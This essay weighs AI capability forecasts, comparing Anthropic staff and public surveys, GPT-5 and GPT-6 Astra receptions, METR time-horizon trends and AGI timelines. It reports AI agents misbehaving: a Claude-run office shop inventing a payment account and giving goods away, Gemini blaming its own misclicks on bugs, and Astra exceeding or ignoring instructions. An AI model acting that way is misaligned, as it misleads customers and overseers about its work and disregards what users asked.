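The agreement about the present is also less solid than it looks. An adult who has never used an agent may be guessing about scientific research and still give the same answer as an employee who has relevant experience. When people described their own work, the two groups differed, with staff more than twice as likely to report that AI cut a task to a quarter of the time. These are self-reports, and METR has found that people can badly overestimate such savings. Still, employees who believe that AI has transformed their own working day have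 an obvious reason to expect more from the next model.

Sacher and colleagues also ran each person's answers through an economic model to estimate the growth they implied. The median was 5.4% a year in 2030 for US adults and 17.1% for staff. By comparison, the American economy grew by 2.2% in 2025. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference between the groups. The respondents did not forecast growth themselves, so the figures depend on the model as well as on their answers.

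The two groups disagreed less about what capable AI would do to jobs. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Most staff thought unemployment would pass 12% by 2030, while most workers thought it would be no higher than about 8%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report on the study. The rate at the time was 4.2%. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the two groups share a rough theory of the labour market but have had different experiences of AI. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it.

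The headline figures exclude adults who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of adults depending on the question. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. The adults came from an online panel that people volunteer to join, so adults without internet access are missing, and weighting by age, income and education can't fully correct for that.

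Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September. The share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%, which is more than sampling error would explain. Between the two surveys, OpenAI had released Astra, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction that VandeHei and Allen say drew 142 million views on X. Few people's working lives can have changed much in a month, so news alone may have changed some people's expectations.

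### How far use and kind of job go

Among Americans who had never used AI, 28% expected it to manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of those who regularly used it at work and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Even if using AI caused the whole difference between the first two groups, regular users would still be 40 points below the staff.

Anthropic's employees, whose AI agents work far longer hours than they do, have much more experience with AI than a typical regular user. IT之家 reports that Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, estimates that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in adopting AI. If experience explains the disagreement, then by early 2028 American workers should hold views similar to those of Anthropic's staff in August 2026. If adoption catches up but views don't, something else must explain it.

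The survey partly shows how much of the gap is due to the kind of work people do. People in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to be able to do the smallest share of their work, which makes sense because so much of it is physical. But workers in computing, engineering and science still expected AI to be able to do only 33% of their work by 2030, or 40% among regular users. The average among Anthropic employees, including lawyers and salespeople, was 75%. Comparing them with regular users in technical jobs therefore still leaves at least 35 of the 47 points between the average worker and the average Anthropic employee.

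An earlier survey supports the same conclusion. Anthropic (2026) launched a survey of Claude users in April and published the first findings in June. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year* reports that about 9,700 people took part, and that Anthropic linked their answers to their usage data. People in jobs where AI can do many of the tasks and people in jobs where it can do few expected about the same increase in how much it can do over the next 12 months. Among these users, the kind of job seems to have little effect on how fast they expect AI to progress at their work.

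Claude users also gave much higher estimates than the general public of how much of their own work AI could do. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that 33% of them put the share at 30 to 60%, another 14% put it at 60 to 90%, and about 4% thought AI could do their entire job. The headline overstates this, because the total reaches half of users only if it includes everyone who answered 30% or more. Still, about half of Claude users thought AI could already do a larger share of their work than the average American worker expected of it by 2030. The questions were not identical, and people whose work suits AI are more likely to use Claude.

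That last problem, self-selection, affects almost everything in both surveys. Claude users who delegated more of their work expected AI to take on a larger share in the coming year. They may have come to expect this by delegating, or delegated because they already expected it. Similarly, people who expect AI to transform science soon are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. A single poll can't show which came first. Anthropic could learn much more by surveying new employees before they start and again a year later.

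### Money and unreleased models

Anthropic's staff have a large financial interest in their own forecast. The company listed its shares in November 2026, and nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. The poll took place three months before the listing, when the value of their shares already depended on what investors expected AI to become.

Someone promoting the product would probably exaggerate what it can do today, but the staff did not do this on the scientific study. They also predicted mass unemployment, which seems unlikely to attract customers, though some critics regard warnings from AI companies as marketing. But an AI company's value rests mainly on expectations about the future, and those are where the staff differ from everyone else. The survey therefore can't rule out a financial motive. That motive can't explain everything,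 though, because ordinary Americans who use AI at work also expect much more from it than those who have never tried it, and few of them can own shares in Anthropic.

Access to unreleased models is a more promising explanation for the disagreement about the future. VandeHei and Allen note that people at AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data for later models months in advance. They therefore learn more about how fast AI is improving than about what current products can do. Two groups could agree about today's AI but disagree about next year's because only one has seen part of it. The survey can't test this because it includes no outsiders with the same access.

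METR's researchers later provided something like that missing comparison. For the review they published in November, Anthropic let them see benchmark scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers. They used that access to estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He thought the internal models made it untenable to see Mythos as a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, though someone looking only at public models could still argue for that view.

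When people outside Anthropic saw more of what its staff see, they moved towards the staff's view. This is better evidence that access matters than anything in the survey, although it comes from a few specialists and concerns the pace of AI research rather than Nobel-level science. It is also hard for others to repeat. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that the company had redacted much of the report, partly to avoid showing competitors how to go faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

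## Two disputed releases: GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

Unequal access explains little of the disagreement over whether GPT-5 succeeded, because OpenAI gave the model to almost everyone in August 2025. Wildeford estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing. These free users also got GPT-5, though apparently without its extended thinking.

Wildeford described GPT-5 as essentially two models glued together. One gave quick answers, and the other reasoned at length about mathematics, science and code. A router chose between them for each question, so users no longer had to know how "4o" differed from "o4".

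GPT-5's launch went badly. Garrison Lovely, a journalist, lists the problems in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. They include technical bugs, confusion about which model was answering, and OpenAI's decision to shut down its older models without warning, which it soon reversed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also raised expectations by saying that GPT-5 scared him and was like having a PhD advisor on any topic.

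### The case for a slowdown

In *GPT-5 hot take*, Marcus saw good progress in many areas but no giant leap. He called GPT-5 "still part of the pack", since xAI's Grok 4 beat it on ARC-AGI-2, and "obviously not AGI". In a longer post, he reported that it still struggled to follow the rules of chess, a weakness of language models he had written about in June. A flaw that persists through several generations of models is decent evidence that the models lack something, but it isn't much evidence about how fast their other abilities are improving.

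The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, offered a reason why the leap had not come. GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their gains to pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. After GPT-4, companies kept expanding this stage, but the gains shrank. From about autumn 2024 they turned to post-training, which improves a pretrained model at particular kinds of task. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Post-training raises a model's scores on the tasks it targets, but Newport didn't expect it to produce more large leaps. Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find 2025's models much more useful than 2024's, despite the better benchmark scores.

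GPT-5 was a poor test of the claim about pretraining. Wildeford guessed from its speed that OpenAI had built it on a fairly small model. He also thought the computing power for a model ten times the scale of GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's biggest, wouldn't exist until the end of the year. If he was right, GPT-5 couldn't show what happens when a company scales up pretraining again, because OpenAI hadn't done it. Wildeford was unsure whether scaling up pretraining was still worthwhile, since GPT-4.5 had disappointed people.

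He did think GPT-5 ruled out one optimistic idea. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people thought reinforcement learning might make models improve extremely fast during 2025. If that had happened, GPT-5 should have been a much larger improvement than it was.

### How the comparison decides the verdict

Wildeford had predicted that METR would give GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes. Because he made the forecast before the result came out, it is better evidence that GPT-5 was on trend than a line drawn afterward. Zvi also concluded that the model was on trend, and added that one disappointing model from one company wouldn't have meant that major progress was years away.

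Lovely objected that critics who declared AI progress over were comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 as a leap over much older technology. He set out METR's time horizons for the whole GPT series, which allow a direct comparison of the two leaps.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Growth since the previous row | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | | |
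| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 33 times | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 times | 6.1 months |

Lovely conceded too much to the critics when he said that an increase of 27 times, compared with 33 times, suggests a relative slowdown. The 33-fold increase took 34 months, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the 27-fold increase took 29 months, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the horizon doubled slightly faster in the later period. The difference is well within METR's measurement error, but these figures show no slowdown.

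Older benchmarks did seem to show a slowdown. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. The gain fell from 67 points to 26, but only 33 points were left to gain after GPT-4. Progress seems to speed up if we count failures instead, since GPT-4 cut them by a factor of three and GPT-5 by a factor of five.

Frequent releases also made the gain harder to notice. GPT-4 was the leading model for about a year, but One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts twenty models that have held the lead since then. If a 27-fold improvement arrives in ten equal steps, each model is only about 1.4 times as good as the last. GPT-5's horizon was about 1.4 times that of o3, OpenAI's previous best reasoning model. Someone who compared each release with the one before would have seen a series of modest upgrades.

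Lovely and Wildeford judged GPT-5's performance on SWE-Bench Verified differently because they compared it with different models. Lovely cited its 65% score as an enormous improvement on GPT-4 Turbo's 2.8%. Wildeford called its result unimpressive because Claude Opus 4.1 had done better.

Newman considered GPT-5 "a wonder" compared with GPT-4, no major technical advance over its immediate predecessors, and something of a letdown compared with the hype. The comparison with its immediate predecessors is the right one for customers choosing a product, who should compare it with the best alternative on sale. Forecasters need to know the change over a fixed period. The comparison with the hype is useful for judging Altman's promises, but it can't measure the speed of AI progress, since a company could change the result just by promising less.

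Some of the coverage also treated practical success as evidence against AGI. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, saying that people would naturally focus more on applications as AI became useful. According to Lovely, the paper had cut the next part of the quote, where Brundage said that the technology was still advancing very rapidly and that today's systems were very limited compared with what was coming. It restored the words after he complained.

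Over 2025, people's expectations of AGI cooled somewhat, but revenue forecasts for AI companies rose. Wildeford forecast that the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be $32 billion at the end of the year, nearly double the $17 billion projected at the start.

### "Everywhere except in the real world"

Newman accepted that the benchmarks showed rapid progress but objected, in the post's subtitle, that progress had come everywhere except in the real world.

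The main example was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran it for about a month, choosing the stock, setting prices and answering customers. It quickly found two suppliers when someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk. But it told customers to pay into an account it had made up, sold goods at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost, and let people talk it into giving things away. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On 1 April it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

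The shop isn't evidence against GPT-5, because an older model from another company ran it. For newer models, Newman turned to AI Village, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent two weeks failing to run a merchandise store. It attributed its problems to a series of software bugs, most of which were its own misclicks. GPT-5 spent its week on Minesweeper and spreadsheet sharing in the same project. Newman could excuse GPT-5's failure to see the board, but it seemed more serious that the model kept playing a game it was hopeless at, fiddling with the zoom, and then spent hours on a side task that hardly mattered.

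These are anecdotes, mostly from single runs, so they can't show how often such agents fail. Gemini's tools also had a real fault at one point. Still, the anecdotes include failures that a benchmark with a clear goal and an automatic score would probably miss, such as forgetting a lesson or choosing the wrong thing to work on. Newman admitted not having thought to ask in April 2024 whether GPT-5 would be able to set priorities. Models at the time failed well before that became the problem.

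### What changed in December 2025

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy was at least as sceptical about agents as Newman. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* quotes him saying that "they just don't work" and reports that he predicted a decade of agents rather than a year. He was still writing about 80% of his code by hand in November, but by December agents wrote 80% of it. Willison (2026) reproduces a February post in which Karpathy said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports that by March Karpathy didn't think he had typed a line of code since December.

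Other programmers described the same change. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) includes an account by someone who had programmed for almost four decades and last wrote code by hand in late 2025. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, by another regular user of coding agents, also reports a meaningful improvement with Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 the same month. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) explains the delay by saying that many programmers spent the December holidays trying the new tools and were ready to use them for real work by January. Willison had not used Claude Code daily before then because it needed correcting too often to save much time. With Opus 4.5, the first result was usually right. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) calls both models incremental improvements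 that crossed "an invisible line", after which coding agents that had made frequent mistakes became reliable enough for everyday use.

That is what we would expect from the reliability arithmetic, although METR's 80% horizon hardly moved between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. METR's curve fitting may be one reason, and another may be that a working agent can run the code, see it fail and try again. Karpathy was especially impressed that agents kept going long after a person would have given up.

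Karpathy still advised programmers with important code to watch the agents "like a hawk". The agents had stopped making simple syntax errors and now made subtler ones, like a hasty junior developer. They built on wrong assumptions without checking them, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. Karpathy thought the main benefit was being able to take on projects that wouldn't have been worth the effort before, rather than speed.

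All of these are self-reports, and METR's first trial is a good reason to distrust programmers' estimates of time saved. But programmers are less likely to be wrong about whether they have handed most of their coding to AI, because that is a change in behaviour. In METR's second trial, a growing number of developers refused to do half their work without AI, which also suggests that behaviour has changed.

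### Which judgements from 2025 held up

Wildeford, Lovely and Zvi were right that GPT-5 was no sign of a stall. One Useful Thing puts the best METR time horizon in April 2026 at 17 hours. GPT-5's horizon was 3.6 hours on METR's newer tasks, so the best horizon had doubled about every three and a half months since GPT-5's release. METR doesn't trust its measurements above 16 hours, but even a much lower figure would rule out a slowdown.

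Marcus was right that GPT-5 wasn't AGI, which few people disputed. His remark that AGI in 2027 was looking "more and more remote by the day" has held up less well, given the later trend. He also told Newport that companies didn't find the new models much more useful, which may have been accurate in August but was out of date for programmers by Christmas.

Newport explained the mechanism better than he predicted its effects. As he said, the largest gains came in areas where post-training works well, especially programming. But he expected these focused improvements to stay small, and within about four months they had changed the way many programmers worked. He had told readers that they could safely ignore tech leaders' wilder claims, at least for the moment. A programmer who applied this advice to the tools too would have missed the change.

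Newman's judgement is harder to assess. His claim that agentic AI seemed farther off than ever looks wrong for software. By the second quarter of 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) was describing agents that carry out "an increasing range of valuable tasks", from writing software to preparing presentations. But Newman had asked for systems that work independently in the open world, and had said they were years away. Sixteen months later, he could still be right. In September 2026 the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg (*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026) that he had to babysit it for three hours.

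GPT-5 itself didn't prove its critics wrong. The models that followed it did, and nobody in August 2025 could have tested those.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying subscribers over the following days. Its training run was OpenAI's largest yet and used more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning for the result. This is some evidence against the idea that pretraining had stopped improving models, although the company doesn't say how much each method contributed.

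OpenAI built Astra to work directly inside other software. In a demonstration described in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. It had also helped to show that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240.

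Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He said people might look back in a few years and date the creation of AGI to "about this model". Jensen Huang of Nvidia was less cautious, writing on 6 September that AGI had arrived and promising 400,000 more GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day.

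By Fortune's count, Huang had declared AGI twice before. In March he defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg asked Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, about that definition. Luria said that Astra could meet it in theory, but that this would remain hypothetical until somebody built such a business with an AI model. Huang's post about Astra didn't mention the definition.

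Astra was far ahead of its predecessor on some tests and level with it on others. These figures come from OpenAI's launch post.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| AutomationBench (multi-step workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
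| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

The last row is a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that measure, GPT-6 barely improved on GPT-5.6 and trailed a model already on sale, so critics could reasonably cite it as evidence that GPT-6 was a disappointment. Most of the attention went to the strongest results, including the near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

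### What the critics said about Astra

Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, said that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He thought the key question was how robust the model's new abilities were. He expected it to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that OpenAI had given early access to enthusiasts but not sceptics, and predicted that the excitement would fade as it had with earlier models. Huang's announcement three days later annoyed him more. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him calling it an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

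Forrester, a consultancy, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. It argued that he had helped to develop a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to his bet with Brundage, in which several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The bet dates from the end of 2024, so Marcus didn't invent those tasks to deny that Astra was AGI. But Forrester has a point about their difficulty, since one task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do.

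Toby Walsh set a much lower bar. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, and one such failure would show that Astra hasn't matched every human ability. But Astra might still be able to do most people's jobs, which is closer to how OpenAI's charter defines AGI.

Rebecca Johnson criticized the definitions of AGI. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what tasks, and with which tools. She said AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem", because a high score shows only that a system is good at that benchmark. She didn't believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no stable definition exists to judge it by. That is a good reason to treat both Brockman's claim and the claim that Astra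 falls short as unproven.

### Using the world as the test

Alberto Romero wrote that AI had become so capable on paper that "the only benchmark left is reality". He compared asking how good a new model is to asking whether a chess engine can beat Magnus Carlsen, when they all can. He wanted to know whether Astra would raise global GDP by 5% or 10% in a year, end poverty, or at least write a passable literary essay. He had not yet used the model and was relying on OpenAI's post and accounts from early testers.

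Romero didn't expect Astra to pass, because institutions and people change slowly. As he put it, "the world moves at the speed of meat". He thought that even in the best case, people would need many years to reorganise things around superhuman AI.

This undermines his own test, because if the world would take years to respond even to a superhuman system, a lack of visible effects in the first year can't distinguish such a system from a merely good one. Economic effects are the right measure of what AI has done so far, but they arrive too late to test what a new model can do.

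Financial markets offer a quicker version of the test, because investors try to anticipate economic effects. Roytburg reports Halperin's argument for watching real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real rates by about one point, so growth of 10% would be unmistakable. Real rates have risen three or four points since 2021, and he attributes some of that to spending on data centres, but Astra hardly moved them. He also cited work by two MIT economists, who found that major model releases tend to coincide with a drop in long-term Treasury yields, averaging over 0.1 percentage points. So investors don't seem to expect explosive economic growth. They might be wrong, and most of them know no more about Astra than other readers of the launch post.

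### A first week of work with Astra

People who used Astra gave more mixed accounts than the announcement or the critics. Yang, who writes a newsletter for product builders, found it "both incredible and frustrating" after less than a week. Astra built four small games, making the 3D models in Blender, a professional graphics program known for its complicated interface. It also gave unusually blunt and useful criticism of Yang's plans.

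Willison (2026) also enjoyed using Astra with Blender. Astra took just under 18 minutes to build a detailed 3D model from a picture of a jewelled egg themed on a television show. An earlier scene of a pelican on a bicycle would have cost $4.24 at the standard price.

ChatPRD gave Astra one conversational instruction to extend a workflow for handling sales leads. Astra took control of the browser, added the missing steps and set the workflow to draft a personal email to each lead and send a copy to the team for review.

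Parrott's *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable* reports that at the newsletter Every, Astra wrote the first draft of a review of itself in one attempt, and a colleague thought Parrott had written it. Astra also used interviews with employees to produce a training curriculum that was close to what the instructor wanted to teach. But Claude Fable 5.1 did better on the complicated apps Every tested.

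Most complaints were that Astra did less or more than users asked. Yang found that it often explained how to do a task instead of doing it, a tendency OpenAI acknowledges in its prompting guide. Every's team kept finding text and interface elements they hadn't asked for, such as a guided breathing exercise in one tester's cosy island game. Kilo, which makes a coding tool, asked for small fixes and often got sprawling changes.

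Yang's worst problem with Astra was that it ignored parts of a written format for producing podcasts, even after a rewrite simplified the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had followed the instructions. In its launch post, OpenAI calls Astra its best model at keeping to existing templates, so either Yang's case is unusual or the company's tests missed something. Yang decided to use Astra for games, strategy and one-off computer tasks, and to keep the older, more predictable Sol for routine work.

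These problems matter a great deal to someone delegating work, even though none of them would lower a model's score in mathematics. They arguably matter to the AGI question too, since most new employees can follow a page of instructions about formatting a podcast.

Firmer evidence on Marcus's prediction came within about ten weeks. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on real freelance projects, Astra produced acceptable work on 20.8% of projects, a remarkable improvement on GPT-5's 1.7% a year earlier. It was still far from outperforming people at most such work, and the index excludes jobs that can't be done at a computer. Brockman's excitement and Marcus's caution both look reasonable given this result, but Brockman's claim to have reached AGI does not, at least by the standard in OpenAI's charter.

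### How the two receptions compare

In 2025 many commentators judged GPT-5 a failure because it wasn't a leap towards AGI, even though it was useful. In 2026 executives said GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, was AGI, and critics asked to see what it could do outside the tests.

The name "GPT-5" led people to expect a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released much of that improvement under other names. Wildeford thought o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, should have been called GPT-5, and Lovely thought the name would have suited o3. If OpenAI had given either model that name, people might have seen the August 2025 release as a pleasant and cheaper upgrade, and fewer might have concluded that progress had stopped.

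The available tests had changed too. Lovely could answer the critics of GPT-5 with benchmarks on which models still had plenty of room to improve. By the time Astra came out, METR's longest tasks were too short for the best models, and the top scores on ARC-AGI-3 were near the maximum. Further results on such tests would have added little, so it made sense for sceptics to ask for evidence from ordinary work. Newman had already asked for the same evidence in August 2025, when a model that could run a small shop without inventing a bank account would have provided much of it. Some enthusiasts still saw the request as another retreat by people who would never be satisfied.

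## Why the two approaches give different timelines

People who extend METR's trend line and people who judge AI by its effects on ordinary work often forecast different events. The first group forecasts when a system able to do most of what people do will first exist, perhaps only inside the company that built it. The second forecasts when firms will have reorganised around such systems, with effects on jobs and output. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat widespread use as a separate stage between these events. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

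One of Sarma and colleagues' examples is less convincing. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires deployment. But the survey questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopted them, and elsewhere they list the gap as an effect of wording. A machine that is better than people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap between the two answers is a good reason not to take any survey's distant dates too literally.

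### Greenblatt's extrapolation from GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt made a forecast of the first type soon after GPT-5 came out, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had thought 2025 might bring very fast progress, with models completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by about August. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt then guessed that horizons would double about every 170 days, and calculated that in about four years models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time.

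METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, so the horizon has to grow about 400-fold to reach that length. That takes log₂(10,020 / 25) ≈ 8.6 doublings, or 1,470 days at 170 days per doubling.

| Time per doubling | Wait from August 2025 | Arrival of the one-month horizon | Arrival if the count restarts in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 days (Greenblatt's guess) | 4.0 years | August 2029 | January 2029 |
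| 131 days (METR's trend since 2023) | 3.1 years | September 2028 | May 2028 |
| 105 days (about the pace from GPT-5 to April 2026) | 2.5 years | February 2028 | January 2028 |

The last column starts from Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon METR estimated in May 2026 at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That leaves about 5.8 doublings. (Starting from a rounder figure of four hours would remove only about a third of a doubling.)

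Progress in those nine months was faster than Greenblatt expected. Going from 25 to 186 minutes is 2.9 doublings, or one every 95 days. Some of the apparent progress came from METR changing its tasks in between, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If its 80% horizon rose by as much, the true pace was about 120 days per doubling. Greenblatt had given only a 25% chance to a one-month horizon by the start of 2028, which would have required doublings every 96 days. That outcome looks more likely now than it did then.

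### What has to hold

The extrapolation assumes that the trend continues for four years, and Greenblatt was not very confident that it would. Growth in computing power will probably slow towards the end of the period. But the doublings may also get faster. Someone who can run a project for several months can probably run one for several years, so beyond a certain length, longer tasks may stop requiring new skills. Starting from a doubling time of 170 days, the four years would shrink to 2.8 if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and grow to six if each took 10% more.

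Greenblatt put the chance of a strong acceleration of this type before the one-month mark at 10 or 15%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put it at about 35%. They were looking at the same data, which could not settle the disagreement because the past doublings fit a steady exponential well enough.

The forecasts also assume that software tasks are representative of other work. Ramez Naam estimated that the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI was about 16 minutes in October 2026, far below the benchmark figures. From that starting point, models would reach a one-month horizon in early 2030 at METR's rate and early 2031 at Greenblatt's. Other fields may be much further behind, but exponential growth would close even very large gaps quickly if those fields improve at a similar rate, as the ones METR has measured seem to. A field whose horizon is a thousandth of software's is ten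 doublings behind, or about three and a half years at 131 days per doubling.

An 80% success rate also has to be enough for the user. An employee who failed at one month-long project in five, without warning, would need a good deal of supervision. On the curve METR fitted to GPT-5, the 95% horizon is about 2.8 doublings shorter than the 80% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 5.7 doublings shorter. If the curve keeps its shape, a user who needs 95% has to wait 15 months past Greenblatt's date, and one who needs 99% has to wait more than two and a half years past it. Two people who agree on all the data can therefore give dates years apart because one of them accepts more failures.

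Greenblatt also placed the one-month horizon before AGI, at the point where AI might start to speed up AI research substantially. Greenblatt's median estimate was around two years from there to fully automated research engineering, then three months to a year and a half before AI could do all of AI research and development. Adding these gaps to August 2029 gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033. This sum of central guesses is crude, but it fits the probabilities in the post. Those were 15% by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033, down from 25% and 50% at the beginning of 2025.

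### Why a changed economy comes later

None of these dates is a forecast of economic change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a capability has little economic effect on its own. Someone has to turn the model into products that suit a hospital or an insurer, staff have to learn to use them, managers have to reorganise the work, and laws and professional rules have to allow it. These steps depend on how quickly people and institutions change, and they took decades for electricity, computing and the internet.

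Electricity is the usual example. Sarma and colleagues cite research, including Narayanan and Kapoor's, that found productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Many owners at first only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. A better motor alone could not produce the bigger gains, which came from redesigning the factory.

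Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AGI isn't a milestone like the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, and it affected the war at once. A company that declares AGI gives businesses and governments nothing specific to act on immediately. Whether a system will transform the economy depends on how it is later used, so on this view people can recognise AGI only in retrospect.

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of when the capability will arrive has a standard deviation of three years, and their estimate of how long diffusion will take after that has a standard deviation of eight. If the two are independent, the standard deviation for the date of economic change is √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5 years. Learning exactly when the capability will arrive would reduce this only to eight years. Under these assumptions, someone interested in the economy has little reason to follow model releases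 closely and would learn more by studying how quickly hospitals change their procedures. If diffusion is instead quick and its length predictable, they would learn more by following model releases.

People also respond to automation by moving to other work. Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for half of all spending, and competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 90%. If people buy the same amounts as before, those tasks now account for 9% of spending. AI still does all of them, but they are no longer half of the "economically valuable work". Under a definition of AGI that counts work by value, like the one in OpenAI's charter, a model can therefore get further from qualifying as AGI as it succeeds.

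The historical comparison has weaknesses, which Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. Companies can distribute software through the cloud almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A capable enough AI might also help with its own adoption, for instance by connecting itself to a firm's old systems. Signing up for a chatbot is much easier than redesigning a hospital. But many programmers changed how they worked within a few months of the models that came out in November 2025, which is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. Their argument is stronger where mistakes have serious consequences and many people have to agree to a change.

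### The reply from AI research

AGI-focused commentators reply that faster AI progress doesn't depend on hospitals adopting AI. The companies that build AI are among its heaviest users, and they most want to automate their own work, which doesn't require finding a customer or retraining an industry. If AI speeds up AI research, the next models will arrive sooner and could speed up research again, while the rest of the economy has hardly begun to adopt the previous generation.

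Some forecasters define their milestones by how useful AI is to AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which describes the AI Futures Model, predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. That could happen within one company and might not show up in national productivity figures for years.

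Researchers who look at how AI companies work disagree about what AI's growing part in research means. Toner, Beers and colleagues describe two camps in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some observers see a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of the software that researchers have always used.

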